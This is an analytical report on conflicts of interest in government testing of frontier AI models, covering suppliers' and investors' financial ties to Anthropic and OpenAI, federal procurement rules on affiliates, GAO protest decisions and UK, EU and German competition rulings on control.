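Amazon depends on two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that Amazon's cloud business had under contract at the end of September. Including OpenAI's contracts would bring the two labs' share to about 43%, assuming that Amazon counts the full value of both labs' contracts in that total. Amazon would therefore have a reason to be lenient toward either lab's models, though it might lose little revenue if a result moved customers from one lab to the other.

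All of the roughly $300 billion in AI computing business that AIStockWire attributes to Oracle comes from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. That figure excludes Oracle's ordinary software business, so it doesn't show how much of the whole company depends on OpenAI. But a test that seriously damaged OpenAI would hurt Oracle's data-centre business more than Amazon's, which could still serve Anthropic.

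### Exclusivity and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

An exclusive contract ties a supplier's prospects more closely to one lab and makes it harder for the lab to leave. The main forms are:

- Sole provider: the lab must buy all its computing from one company.
- Right of first refusal: the lab can look elsewhere for new capacity, but its existing provider has the first chance to supply it.
- Exclusive resale: only one cloud provider can sell access to the lab's models.
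- Custom chips: the provider designs chips to suit the lab's models, and the lab adapts its software to them. The contract may leave the lab free to go, but moving means rewriting a lot of code.

In 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in the October 2025 restructuring, when OpenAI promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. The same agreement extended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, according to statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. An April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive.

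Microsoft has become less exclusive to OpenAI while earning more from it. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) describes the companies as still closely tied financially, although the details of the revenue remain vague. Exclusivity gave Microsoft a share of whatever OpenAI spent on computing, while OpenAI's $250 billion promise gives it a fixed sum. A single bad test would therefore affect Microsoft's income from OpenAI less, provided that OpenAI can pay.

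Microsoft now also sells the models of OpenAI's competitors. By January 2026, more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, according to Microsoft. In July its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that in the system Microsoft was building "every model is substitutable". Selling many labs' models gives Microsoft less reason to favour any one of them, but it also sells its own. On the same call, Nadella said that Microsoft's security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, performed better than Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost when combined with Microsoft's own security software. If an agency hired Microsoft to measure Mythos's hacking ability, it would be hiring a competitor that had already told investors its own product was better.

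Microsoft's custom chip, Maia 200, runs both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. A strong test result for an OpenAI model could therefore help Microsoft advertise its chips as well as its cloud. Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on one chip design. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years building software that spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD graphics chips.

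### When a chip maker sells to everyone

Nvidia supplies nearly every frontier lab, directly or through cloud providers. If a test moved customers from one lab to another, Nvidia would neither gain nor lose if both labs bought the same amount of its equipment per dollar of sales. A company that supplies all the labs has a financial interest in which one gains customers only if the labs use different amounts of its product or owe it different amounts of money.

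In a hypothetical case, Lab A spends 80 cents of each computing dollar on Nvidia chips, while Lab B, which also uses other companies' chips, spends only 30 cents. If a bad result for Lab A moved $5 billion of computing spending to Lab B, Nvidia would lose $4 billion of sales and gain $1.5 billion, a net loss of $2.5 billion. If a bad result for Lab B moved the same amount to Lab A, Nvidia would gain $2.5 billion of sales.

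Nvidia is a less neutral judge of Google's models than of OpenAI's because Google designs its own TPUs and uses them for Gemini. Nvidia would probably gain if customers left Gemini for a lab that relies more on Nvidia chips. Anthropic is a harder case because it uses four kinds of chip and can shift work between them. Both Nvidia and an agency would need to know the mix to work out Nvidia's interest.

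Broadcom's interest is much more concentrated. Besides leasing equipment to Anthropic, it has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose its rent and the money it has lent, and could also have to repay the leasing company's debt. Broadcom would therefore be a poor choice to test an Anthropic model, even though it owns only a small stake in Anthropic.

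AMD has large ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. It agreed to supply Anthropic with computing and buy up to $5 billion of its stock, KSL reported, and OpenAI can earn a large block of AMD shares by installing AMD's chips. AMD might be fairly neutral between the two, but it would have a reason to prefer either of them to a lab that buys nothing from it.

### Renting computers from a rival

SpaceX owns the business that builds the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. It also rents space in its Colossus and Colossus II data centres to Anthropic. The first agreements, in May 2026, set the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total as nearly $45 billion. By October further deals had raised the total to as much as $120.5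 billion. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on. In the third quarter it spent about $3.3 billion a month on all its computing and infrastructure.

If the government hired SpaceX to test Claude, SpaceX could help its own model, Grok, by reporting that Claude was dangerous. But it would also risk losing Anthropic, which pays it about $37 billion a year to rent computing capacity. A finding that took Claude off the market for a month probably wouldn't affect those payments, but one that shut down Anthropic's best models for a year might lead Anthropic to cancel the contract.

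The problem also arises when the lab renting the computers does the testing. If Anthropic tested Grok, it would be judging a product of SpaceX, which rents it computing capacity. From early 2027 SpaceX too will be able to end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic might find it hard to replace that much capacity so quickly. A competitor would normally have a reason to be harsh, but one that depends on its rival for computing might be lenient.

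Anthropic would be in a similar position if it tested Gemini. Google can't easily cancel its main computing contract with Anthropic, but it could decide how generous to be with any extra computing. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. Google can also delay some of its promised funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. None of this would force Anthropic to give Gemini a good mark, but its managers could see the risk in a damaging report without any threat from Google.

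Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on competitors through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners build and manage data centres and Anthropic leases the computing. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Broadcom is Anthropic's largest source of infrastructure financing this year, well ahead of Google and Amazon. Anthropic would still owe a great deal to a supplier, but Broadcom has no frontier model for Anthropic to test.

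## When are two firms affiliates under federal procurement rules?

Two firms are affiliates if one controls or can control the other, or if a third party controls or can control both. This definition, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 2* (2026), applies throughout the regulation. It covers individuals as well as companies and sets no ownership percentage at which control begins. The government is rewriting the regulation. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, counts two sets of proposed rules so far in 2026 and expects a final set. The Department of Energy's interim text, *RFO Parts 2 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), keeps the old definition of affiliates word for word.

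### Direct, indirect and common control

Control is the power to run another firm, and a firm can hold it directly, for example by owning all the shares, or indirectly, through another company. Suppose a cloud provider owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a lab, and every share carries one vote. The provider's economic interest in the lab is only 36%, but it can decide how the holding company votes, and those votes are enough to outvote the lab's other shareholders. The provider and the lab are therefore affiliates.

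Amazon's shares in Anthropic, by contrast, were worth about $161 billion on the first day of trading, but Amazon can't elect any directors with them. Because the definition of an affiliate depends on power over decisions, a firm can have a very large financial stake in a lab without being its affiliate.

Two firms can be affiliates without owning any part of each other if a third party controls both. In GAO's 1995 decision, the consulting firm Lewin-VHI was an affiliate of Value Behavioral Health, the company that stood to win the mental health subcontract, because Value Health owned both. A founder who controlled two companies would also make them affiliates. An investor with shares in two companies makes them affiliates only if it can control both, so Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic don't by themselves make the labs affiliates of each other.

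If a contracting officer decided that Microsoft could control OpenAI, every other company Microsoft controls would also become an affiliate of OpenAI, even if that company had never dealt with the lab.

The words "can control" cover unused power, so an investor with 55% of a lab's votes is an affiliate even if it leaves the managers alone. Elsewhere in the same part, the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines a contractor's "segment" to include subsidiaries in which the parent owns less than a majority, but only if the parent "exercises control" over them. The drafters evidently accepted that a firm can control another without owning most of it. For affiliates, they did not require the firm to exercise that control.

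### The missing word in subpart 9.5

The word "affiliate" does not appear in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the long-standing rules on organizational conflicts of interest. None of the subpart's nine worked examples involves a parent, subsidiary or sister company. Its rule on evaluators covers a contractor that would judge its own offers or a competitor's. A sister company's bid is neither the contractor's own nor a competitor's, so on a literal reading the rule did not cover Lewin-VHI's work for the agency.

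The general definition of a conflict, in part 2, is wider. It covers "other activities or relationships with other persons" that might impair a contractor's objectivity, and an affiliate easily counts as such a person. But the definition doesn't specify whether a contracting officer should treat the affiliate's interest as the contractor's own. GAO took that step in a 1991 decision, *ICF Inc.*, and explained it at length in 1995.

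### How the Aetna decision treated sister companies

Lawyers call the 1995 decision *Aetna*, after one of the two protesters. The consulting firm in the case had earlier faced a similar but smaller conflict. In October 1992 the firm, then called Lewin, told the military health agency that Value Health would probably buy it. A Value Health subsidiary was due to supply software to one of the bidders, Foundation Health. The software was worth less than $3 million over about five years, or 0.06% of Foundation's price.

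The agency's officials at first told Lewin that only stopping the acquisition would resolve the conflict, and wrote that it could not continue as their consultant on the contract. About a month later they changed their minds, apparently in large part because they needed Lewin-VHI's help. They approved a plan by Value Health's outside lawyer that barred contact between the two subsidiaries' staff. They also committed to hiding bidders' identities from Lewin-VHI when feasible and to checking its work closely. GAO later found that the agency had not hidden Foundation's identity in any part of the evaluation of its proposal, and saw no evidence of close checking.

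In March 1994 QualMed, a rival bidder, began negotiating with Value Behavioral Health over the mental health subcontract. At about $183 million, it was more than 50 times the size of the software deal. The same lawyer revised the 1992 plan for the new situation, and his changes made the conflict look smaller than it was:

- The 1992 plan had pointed out that the two firms it covered had no directors in common. He deleted that passage, and Lewin-VHI and Value Behavioral Health had three of their four directors in common.
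- He added a statement that the two companies shared no officers. They had the same corporate secretary.
- In 1992 he had given the value of the work as a percentage of revenue. This time he gave a percentage of earnings, without the dollar figure.

Value Health argued that earnings were the fairer measure because much of the revenue would pass through to doctors. But its press release about the award gave only revenue: a $200 million subcontract, with $38 million expected in the first year. Value Health also argued that the shared secretary's role was trivial and that the boards seldom met, if ever. GAO replied that these facts were plainly relevant and that Value Health should have included them in a document meant to identify the conflict. GAO found no evidence that anyone had meant to deceive the agency.

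The agency could have caught the changes by comparing the two plans, but apparently nobody did. Its lawyer cleared the arrangement in a phone message to Value Health's lawyer. The contracting officer did not see the plan until some time after May, and an acting contracting officer who had taken no real part in reviewing it signed it in July. The agency's lawyer wrote a legal opinion that evidently found the plan acceptable, but attorney-client privilege kept the opinion out of GAO's record. That record contained no analysis of the conflict made by any official at the time.

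An official not directly involved in the contract had informally suggested one further safeguard. A second consulting firm, instead of Lewin-VHI, scored the part of the mental health bids that seemed most subjective. Lewin-VHI's staff still scored other parts, including those of their sister company's bid. They also attended meetings about all the mental health scores, held in their own offices, where they played devil's advocate against the second firm's scores. Some scores changed as a result. In the end, the agency's formula put Foundation less than 0.2% ahead of QualMed, but officials treated this as a tie and chose QualMed.

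Value Health stressed Lewin-VHI's tradition of autonomy and called its tie to the sister company tenuous. GAO refused as a matter of law to distinguish between the two affiliates, and it wasn't persuaded on the facts either. All the Value Health companies cooperated in finding business, and Lewin-VHI had given the executive who led the evaluation team a goal of working with another Value Health company to market a product. QualMed's bid advertised Lewin-VHI as a help to Value Health and "an effective voice in Washington".

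GAO accepted that the wall between staff might have worked as intended. The evaluators may have leaked nothing and felt no pressure, and their pay may not have depended on the result. But the problem was "an organizational, not an individual, conflict of interest", which these precautions did not remove.

The holding is more convincing as a precaution against undetectable bias than as an account of how bias gets into a score. A firm's interest can affect a score only through the people who do the scoring, so if none of them feels that interest, there may be no bias. The defenders of the award made much the same argument. But the evaluation depended on whether the evaluators found a bidder's promises persuasive, and the agency had no good way to check whether the firm's interest had influenced them. GAO also considered avoiding the appearance of impropriety a key purpose of the conflict rules.

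GAO agreed with Value Health that automatically banning affiliates from judging one another would contradict subpart 9.5, which requires contracting officers to mitigate conflicts where they can. It described the 1992 software deal as negligible compared with the subcontract. So an agency must always count an affiliate's interest, but the seriousness of the conflict depends on the money at stake and the kind of judgment involved.

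The defenders also wanted a chance to seek a waiver, which lets an agency head set the conflict rules aside when that serves the government's interest. GAO saw no overriding government interest in a waiver for a purchase of that size. It recommended awarding the contract to Foundation, if otherwise appropriate.

Value Health wholly owned both subsidiaries, so the *Aetna* decision does not discuss how much ownership makes two firms affiliates. It would not help an agency settle a doubtful case, such as whether a cloud provider that owns a quarter of a lab is its affiliate, though it does show what follows if it is.

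### What the Air Force did not ask in Solutions71

Thirty years later, GAO's *Solutions71, LLC* (2025) again involved a sister company. The Navajo Nation owns Diné Development Corporation, the parent of both DDC IT Services and Diné Source. In June 2025 the Air Force gave DDC IT an $18.2 million order to maintain GEOMAP, a mapping system for its engineers. Diné Source already had a contract, running to April 2027, to support the Air Force's civil engineering systems, including GEOMAP. Solutions71, a losing bidder, protested that Diné Source would oversee its own affiliate's work.

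The Air Force then investigated, and in July it found no conflict. It considered only Diné Source's testing of the code that DDC IT would write. The testers compare the code with standard parameters, a separate government organization tests it again, and the government makes the final decision. The Air Force concluded that these safeguards were enough.

GAO sustained the protest on December 30 because the Air Force had not asked what else Diné Source did under its contract. Diné Source gave technical advice on the mapping system, tracked the effects of changes and recommended further adjustments. Its recommendations could affect the work its sister company had to do, and the Air Force had not considered whether that might bias its advice.

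The government's final approval of the code didn't remove the conflict of interest either, because officials would still be acting on advice from a firm with an interest in the outcome. An agency that hired a lab's affiliate to test the lab's model would face the same problem, even if its own officials made the final decision about release.

GAO left open whether the two contracts could coexist. It recommended that the Air Force investigate properly and then mitigate any conflict, waive it, or explain in writing why there was none. GAO had ruled against agencies on similar grounds before, including in a 2018 protest by C2C Innovative Solutions, where the agency had failed to consider that the winner's affiliate held a broader contract under which the affiliate might oversee the winner's work.

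Solutions71 also complained about unequal access to information. Diné Source's staff had attended regular meetings about GEOMAP, and one had suggested what experience and certifications the new contract should require. That knowledge might have helped a bidder, but DDC IT stated in writing that nobody from Diné Source had worked on its bid or shared anything with the people who did. Solutions71 had no hard facts to the contrary, so GAO rejected the complaint and let the Air Force's finding stand.

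A firm is automatically treated as having its affiliate's financial interests, but not its affiliate's knowledge. *Aetna* had allowed for this difference by limiting its holding to biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. Money that one subsidiary earns benefits the shared owner even if the two subsidiaries' staff never speak, while confidential information helps the other subsidiary only if someone shares it.

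Each Diné company had its own leadership and ran its own operations, although both could use their parent's shared services. GAO noted this but did not treat the companies' autonomy as a reason to consider their interests separate. It also did not go through the regulation's definition of affiliates in detail, because one company owned both.

### Affiliates in the January 2025 proposal

Under *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition*, a rule proposed in the Federal Register in January 2025, a conflict would exist when "an entity or its affiliate(s)" has impaired objectivity or an unfair competitive advantage. The conflict could come from relationships "with other entities or their affiliates", so a contracting officer would have to look for affiliates on both sides. If a tester's sister company worked for a subsidiary of the lab whose model was under test, that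 relationship would count.

The proposal would not change who is an affiliate. Its three amendments to the definitions in part 2 delete a cross-reference, add a definition of contractor teams and replace the definition of organizational conflict. The definition of affiliates keeps the phrase "controls or can control" and sets no percentage. A cloud provider that can't control a lab would still not be its affiliate, although the proposal's wording on other financial interests might cover it.

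On impaired objectivity, the proposal mostly codifies what GAO already does. It goes further on unequal access to information, which would include access that the government gave to a bidder's affiliate. Some bidders would have to declare whether they or any affiliate had such access. That duty would probably have covered Diné Source's meetings, but the outcome for Solutions71 might have been the same, because the information must also help the bidder win the contract.

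The Federal Register text is less strict about firewalls between staff than *Aetna*. It warns that a firewall against sharing information "may not adequately address" a conflict involving an affiliate. For suitable cases, it suggests a barrier that keeps corporate officials with a direct interest in the affiliate's performance from influencing the contractor's work. In *Aetna*, that would have meant keeping the three shared directors away from the evaluation. Such a barrier protects evaluators from pressure by senior officials, but the group would still have an interest in the subcontract.

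The proposal would also let officers distinguish between close and distant affiliates in some situations. When a contractor accepts a ban on future work, the ban normally covers its affiliates too, but an affiliate could ask for a waiver. The officer could then consider the two firms' financial relationship, how they share information, whether their work overlaps, what controls they have, and their corporate structure.

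These are sensible questions about a lab and its investors, but this part of the proposal uses them only to release firms that already count as affiliates. The ban would cover two subsidiaries that have almost no contact with each other, though they could ask to be released from it. It would never cover an investor as an affiliate if that investor owned a quarter of a lab but did not control it.

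The proposal would let an officer rely on a bidder's disclosures if no information conflicts with them, whereas in *Aetna* (1995) GAO faulted the military health agency for relying only on Value Health's own account. The agency might still have lost under the proposed text, because the 1992 plan was in its own files and differed from the new one. An agency without an older document to compare would find it easier to defend relying on the bidder.

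### Evidence of control through a minority stake

The rules on debarment, the process by which the government bars a firm from its contracts, come closest to listing the evidence of control. Signs of control in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.403 Definitions* include overlapping management or ownership, shared facilities and equipment, and common use of employees. Another sign is a new business, set up after a debarment, with much the same managers or owners as the debarred firm.

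These definitions apply only to debarment and are evidently meant in part to catch firms that reopen under another name. A contracting officer could use them, with some care, as a checklist for conflicts of interest. Taken literally, "shared facilities" might cover any lab that trains its models in a cloud provider's data centre, but renting a supplier's machines doesn't give the supplier control of the lab.

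For a minority stake, the more useful evidence would be:

- **Votes that shareholders actually cast.** If an investor has 40% of the votes and holders of only 75% take part, the investor casts 53% of the votes and wins every ordinary ballot. With 25% of the votes at the same meeting it would cast a third and could lose.
- **Power over the board.** A right to appoint most of the directors would be strong evidence whatever the size of the stake. One seat, or a non-voting observer like the one Microsoft had at OpenAI until July 2024, gives an investor information and some influence.
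- **Contract terms on management decisions.** An investor might have the right to approve budgets, replace the chief executive or decide when the lab releases a model. A licence or a share of revenue gives it money or technology without the power to direct anyone.
- **Rights to acquire control later.** An investor with an option on most of a lab's votes can't direct the lab today, but might be able to whenever it chose to exercise the option. That arguably falls within "can control". Amazon's notes are a weaker case, because converting them would give it more shares that don't elect directors.
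- **People in both firms.** Shared directors and officers matter more if they can outvote the others or have a say in the work under test.

One question the definition leaves open is whether a veto counts as control. An investor that can block a merger or a new share issue has power over the lab but can't make it do anything, and the text refers simply to control. It seems more natural not to count vetoes that only protect the value of a stake. A veto over the annual budget or the choice of chief executive would come much closer to running the company.

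Another question is whether economic dependence can amount to control. A supplier that could cut off most of a lab's computing could put heavy pressure on its managers, perhaps more than a shareholder with a tenth of the votes could. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists contractual relationships as a factor in its separate test for affiliates of small businesses, but that test is used only to decide whether a firm is small. Most contracting officers would probably look for votes and board seats, and treat a lab's dependence on a supplier as a different kind of problem.

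Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an officer investigating must start with sources inside the government or other readily available ones, such as business directories and trade journals. The regulation also cautions against burdensome requests for information. Anthropic's prospectus now shows which shares can vote and who elects the directors. For OpenAI, an officer would have to ask the companies for the shareholder agreements, or rely on Microsoft's accounts and a leaked list.

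A rival trying to prove control from outside would have a harder time, since GAO requires protesters to identify "hard facts", not just suspicions. GAO also defers to an agency that has given a possible conflict meaningful consideration. If an officer obtained the agreements, reviewed the investor's voting and board rights and concluded in writing that the investor could not control the lab, a protest would probably fail, even if another officer might have read the agreements differently.

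## Have competition authorities found that an investor controls a lab?

No competition authority has found that Microsoft controls OpenAI, or that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic. The closest finding is in a March 2025 decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft could exert "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, which is one step short of control.

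Merger authorities study control because it helps determine whether they may review a deal. Before asking whether a deal harms competition, an authority usually has to show that the deal ties the two firms closely enough and that the target does enough business in its territory. All the cases about these three partnerships ended at that stage. When an authority says a partnership "does not qualify" for review, the investor may have no influence over the lab, but it may also have gained its influence too long ago for the authority to examine, or the lab's local sales may be too small.

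### The UK's three levels of control

The CMA recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence: the investor can materially influence the company's policy.
- De facto control: the investor can determine that policy without a majority of the votes.
- Legal control: the investor has a controlling interest, usually more than half of the votes.

"Policy" means the company's strategic direction and its behaviour in the market. An investor can trigger a review by reaching any of these levels or by moving from a lower one to a higher one, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

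Material influence often comes from votes. British companies need 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, such as a change to their constitution. A shareholder with 20% of all votes can block one if only 75% are cast, because it then holds about 27% of the votes cast. Board seats, loans and supply contracts can also give an investor influence. For example, a lender might threaten to withdraw its money unless the company drops a plan. With AI labs, the CMA asks whether a computing or distribution contract makes the lab so dependent that the supplier can sway its commercial policy. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA set out this approach in its decision on Microsoft and the French lab Mistral, where it found no material influence.

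An investor that can veto a company's plans may have material influence over the company, but it has de facto control only if it can decide what those plans will be. The CMA accepts there is no "bright line" between the two, so it looks at how a relationship works in practice as well as the contracts.

### Microsoft's place on the ladder

The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its new agreements with OpenAI. The CMA again did not investigate, because it thought that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new agreements didn't change this. The CMA generally has four months to act on a completed deal, counted from the deal or from when it learns the material facts, whichever is later. By the time it investigated, it could no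 longer review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, and could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and it then offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board took him back, which it did on November 21. The CMA suspected that Microsoft's part in his return might be a sign that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and it began investigating on December 8. *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA's page for the case, shows that the formal inquiry was launched on March 4, 2025 and the decision was announced the next day.

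The CMA weighed three sources of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Microsoft had few formal governance rights, although it had invested over $13 billion. It couldn't appoint a director, and its votes mostly covered the usual protections for a financial investor. Agreements from 2019 and 2021 had allowed it to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed the right. In Altman's dismissal and return, the CMA judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board had told Microsoft about the dismissal less than an hour beforehand. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board. Microsoft influenced the choice of new directors only through Altman, and its role was not decisive.

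Microsoft had more power as OpenAI's supplier of computing. It had been the exclusive supplier for years, and the CMA concluded that it could use this position to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI. Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and its rights over how OpenAI sold its products. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the project did not go ahead. OpenAI's deal with Apple did go ahead, apparently with Microsoft's acceptance.

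The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with Microsoft's commercial objectives. But OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests when it found other computing suppliers, raised money from new investors and made deals with other companies. The CMA decided that Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI but could not determine its policy. At this first stage, the CMA asks only whether control "is or may be the case", so a finding of no control is fairly firm.

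However, the conclusion applies to March 2025. The CMA relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft had announced the main ones six weeks earlier. The decision doesn't settle whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023 or 2024, when its exclusive rights were stronger.

The companies' own accounts also changed or conflicted. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position, though the published decision omits the details. By then Microsoft had acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. A contracting officer who relied on OpenAI's first answer would have recorded no material influence.

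### Google and Amazon at Anthropic

In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (November 19, 2024), the CMA decided that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, its convertible notes could convert only into more non-voting shares, and it had no board seat. Google had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.

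Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, its main cloud provider at the time, and sold its models through several channels. The CMA read internal documents from Google and Anthropic and found a lot of contact between the two companies, mostly about technical matters. It found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy, and the contracts did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for its decisions.

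Google's consultation rights were in a private side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, during its separate inquiry into Amazon. An agency that relied on public documents would probably have missed them.

The Amazon inquiry ended on September 27, 2024, without a finding on influence. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the case failed because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together did not supply 25% of any category of goods or services in the UK. Amazon had by then invested $4 billion through notes convertible into non-voting shares and had consultation rights like Google's, but it denied having material influence. The CMA thought that such rights, together with computing and distribution contracts, could in principle contribute to a finding of influence, but it did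 not need to decide. The decision is therefore not evidence about Amazon's power over Anthropic in either direction, though commentators sometimes group it with the others as a clearance.

### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission can review a partnership as a merger only if one side gains control of the other "on a lasting basis", a spokesperson told Fortune (2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* (2024) that the Commission had decided over the summer that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The companies had never formally notified the Commission of the partnership, and she gave few details of the evidence. The Commission then turned to the rules against abuse of market power and asked about the partnership's exclusivity clauses, according to ABC News' *European Union's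 competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

The EU's test for control, decisive influence, is broader than the UK's de facto control in one respect, because a minority investor can meet it through a veto over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments, according to Global Legal Post's *European Union*, a guide to the EU rules. In one case a 23.93% stake was enough because the other shareholders were fragmented and rarely came to meetings. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, a quarter, is slightly larger, but the OpenAI Foundation holds a similar stake and appoints the board.

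German merger control covers deals that give an investor only "material competitive influence", which is less than control. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, assumed that Microsoft had gained this influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But Microsoft had to notify the deal only if OpenAI also had substantial activities in Germany, and it had none until 2023. The authority concluded that the relationship was no longer deepening by then. The decision is dated September 23 in the Bundeskartellamt's *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), and was published on November 15, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

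The German statement adds that the two companies are "not considered to be affiliated" under competition law. The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines affiliation differently, so an American contracting officer shouldn't rely on the statement to decide whether the companies are affiliates. But it does show that under German law, as under the American rules, an investor can have considerable influence without being an affiliate.

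The Bundeskartellamt (2024) did find a de facto takeover in another deal, in which Microsoft hired the workforce of Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, and obtained rights to its technology. Inflection did too little business in Germany for the deal to be reviewed there. Brazil's authority ordered a merger review of the same deal, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). So authorities are willing to examine a deal as a possible takeover without a formal purchase, and the lack of one doesn't explain why they found no control at OpenAI.

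### Would the conclusions hold today?

| Authority and partnership | Finding on influence or control | Why the review stopped | Would it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundeskartellamt, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Material competitive influence | OpenAI's German business was too small until 2023, and the tie had not deepened since | Influence: probably. Small German business: no |
| European Commission, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2024 (Vestager) | No control | No control | Probably |
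| CMA, Amazon and Anthropic, 2024 | None made | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' joint market share were too small | Small UK sales: almost certainly not |
| CMA, Google and Anthropic, 2024 | No material influence | No material influence | Probably, but with less confidence |
| CMA, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2025 | High material influence, no de facto control | Influence dated from 2019 | Probably |

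When the CMA decided the OpenAI case, it didn't know how large a stake Microsoft would have after OpenAI's planned restructuring, or what rights the stake would carry. Microsoft now owns about a quarter of the company but no longer has its right of first refusal on new computing or its exclusive licence, so two of the three sources of influence have weakened since the decision. Vaithyanathan argues that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft "never resolved into independence" and instead became a large shareholding and a new set of contracts. That is a good reason to think Microsoft still has material influence, but it doesn't show that Microsoft can now determine OpenAI's policy.

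A later merger notice, sent to the European Commission in April 2026 about a joint venture with SoftBank, described the OpenAI operating company as controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission received notification of OpenAI OpCo, SoftBank Group Corp* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI-Ona deal sparks regulatory review in Australia* (2026) describes OpenAI's parent company the same way. These reviews concerned other deals, so they are weaker evidence about whether Microsoft controls OpenAI than an investigation of Microsoft itself.

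The CMA dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's UK sales were not above £70 million, but they almost certainly are now. Anthropic's total sales in the third quarter of 2026 came to nearly $70 billion at an annual rate. At the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024, £70 million is about $88 million, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if just 0.13% of its sales came from UK customers. The CMA would still need a recent deal that gave Amazon material influence for the first time or raised its level of control. Amazon has invested much more since the decision, but its shares still have no vote on ordinary matters.

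The finding on Google rested on Google having no votes or directors at Anthropic, and on Anthropic's ability to buy computing elsewhere. Those facts have not changed much, but Google has since become a far larger investor and supplier, and some of its promised funding is still conditional. This would worry the CMA more if Anthropic had little cash of its own.

Newer inquiries into these companies deal with subjects other than control. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, concerns Microsoft's position in business software. The FTC's latest investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is about possible harm to consumers, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC's 2025 staff study described the investors' rights without deciding whether any of them amounted to control. In Germany, a bill before the Bundestag would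 raise the turnover thresholds for merger review by 14% to 50% and adjust the test based on a deal's value. These changes could affect which deals the Bundeskartellamt reviews.

### What the findings mean for affiliate status

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's test for affiliates is the power to control. The UK's categories of de facto and legal control fit that test, but material influence doesn't fit it well. The decisions on OpenAI are therefore good evidence that Microsoft is not its affiliate, though they wouldn't bind a contracting officer or GAO. The CMA could demand internal documents and spent well over a year on the case, and few contracting officers could do the same.

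The CMA found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. A company protesting a contract might still argue that Microsoft controls OpenAI, since UK law calls material influence a level of control and the American definition sets no ownership percentage. That argument is weak because UK law uses the broad label to decide which deals the CMA may examine. The American regulation doesn't make clear whether a veto counts as control. But Microsoft presumably had no veto over OpenAI's budget or senior appointments in 2024, because the EU treats such a veto as control and concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI.

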